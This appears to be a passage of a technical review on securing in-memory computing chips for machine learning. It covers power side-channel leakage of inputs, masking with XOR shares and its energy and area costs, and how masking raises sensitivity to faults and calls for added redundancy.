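Parallel computation hides inputs less well than it hides weights. The chip that Wilhelmstätter and colleagues measured has 256 rows and 32 columns of weights working at once, far more than the eight units in the FPGA experiment. It still leaked the input image, because all the columns share the same input and their power use rises and falls together.

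### Splitting data instead of copying it

Masking, which splits each secret bit into random shares, is a stronger defence than random power use. *Secure Digital In-Memory Compute for Machine Learning Applications* (Ashok, 2024) describes a manufactured chip that uses three shares whose XOR gives the original bit, so 1 might become 0, 1 and 0, or 1, 1 and 1. No part of the circuit handles all the shares of a value, so the circuit's power use does not depend on the data. The chip computes digitally, which avoids the loss of precision that noise and mismatched cells cause in analog designs. *Digital In-Memory Compute For Machine Learning Applications With Input And Model Security* (Ashok, Maji and colleagues, 2025) reports that such a design resisted practical attacks beyond a million samples with no loss of accuracy.

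Masking has a far higher overhead than ARMOR-IMC's 6.5%. With 4-bit weights and 1-bit inputs, it cut the chip's energy efficiency by a factor of 13, from 90.2 to 6.94 trillion operations per second per watt. Performance per unit of area fell by a factor of six.

Masking also makes the circuit more sensitive to faults. With three shares, a single flip changes the result, so if each share flips independently with probability p, the bit is wrong with probability about 3p. At p = 0.01, that is 2.9%, compared with 1% for an unprotected bit and 0.03% for a bit stored three times, as in RESQ.

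A chip that needs both kinds of protection therefore has to add redundancy to the shares. *RS-Mask* (2019) describes how cipher designers have done this with parity bits or MACs that are also split into shares. Miškovský proposes combining masking with modular redundancy to take less area than applying the two separately. The remaining obstacle for in-memory computing is overhead, because masking already removes most of the energy savings that were the reason for computing in memory.
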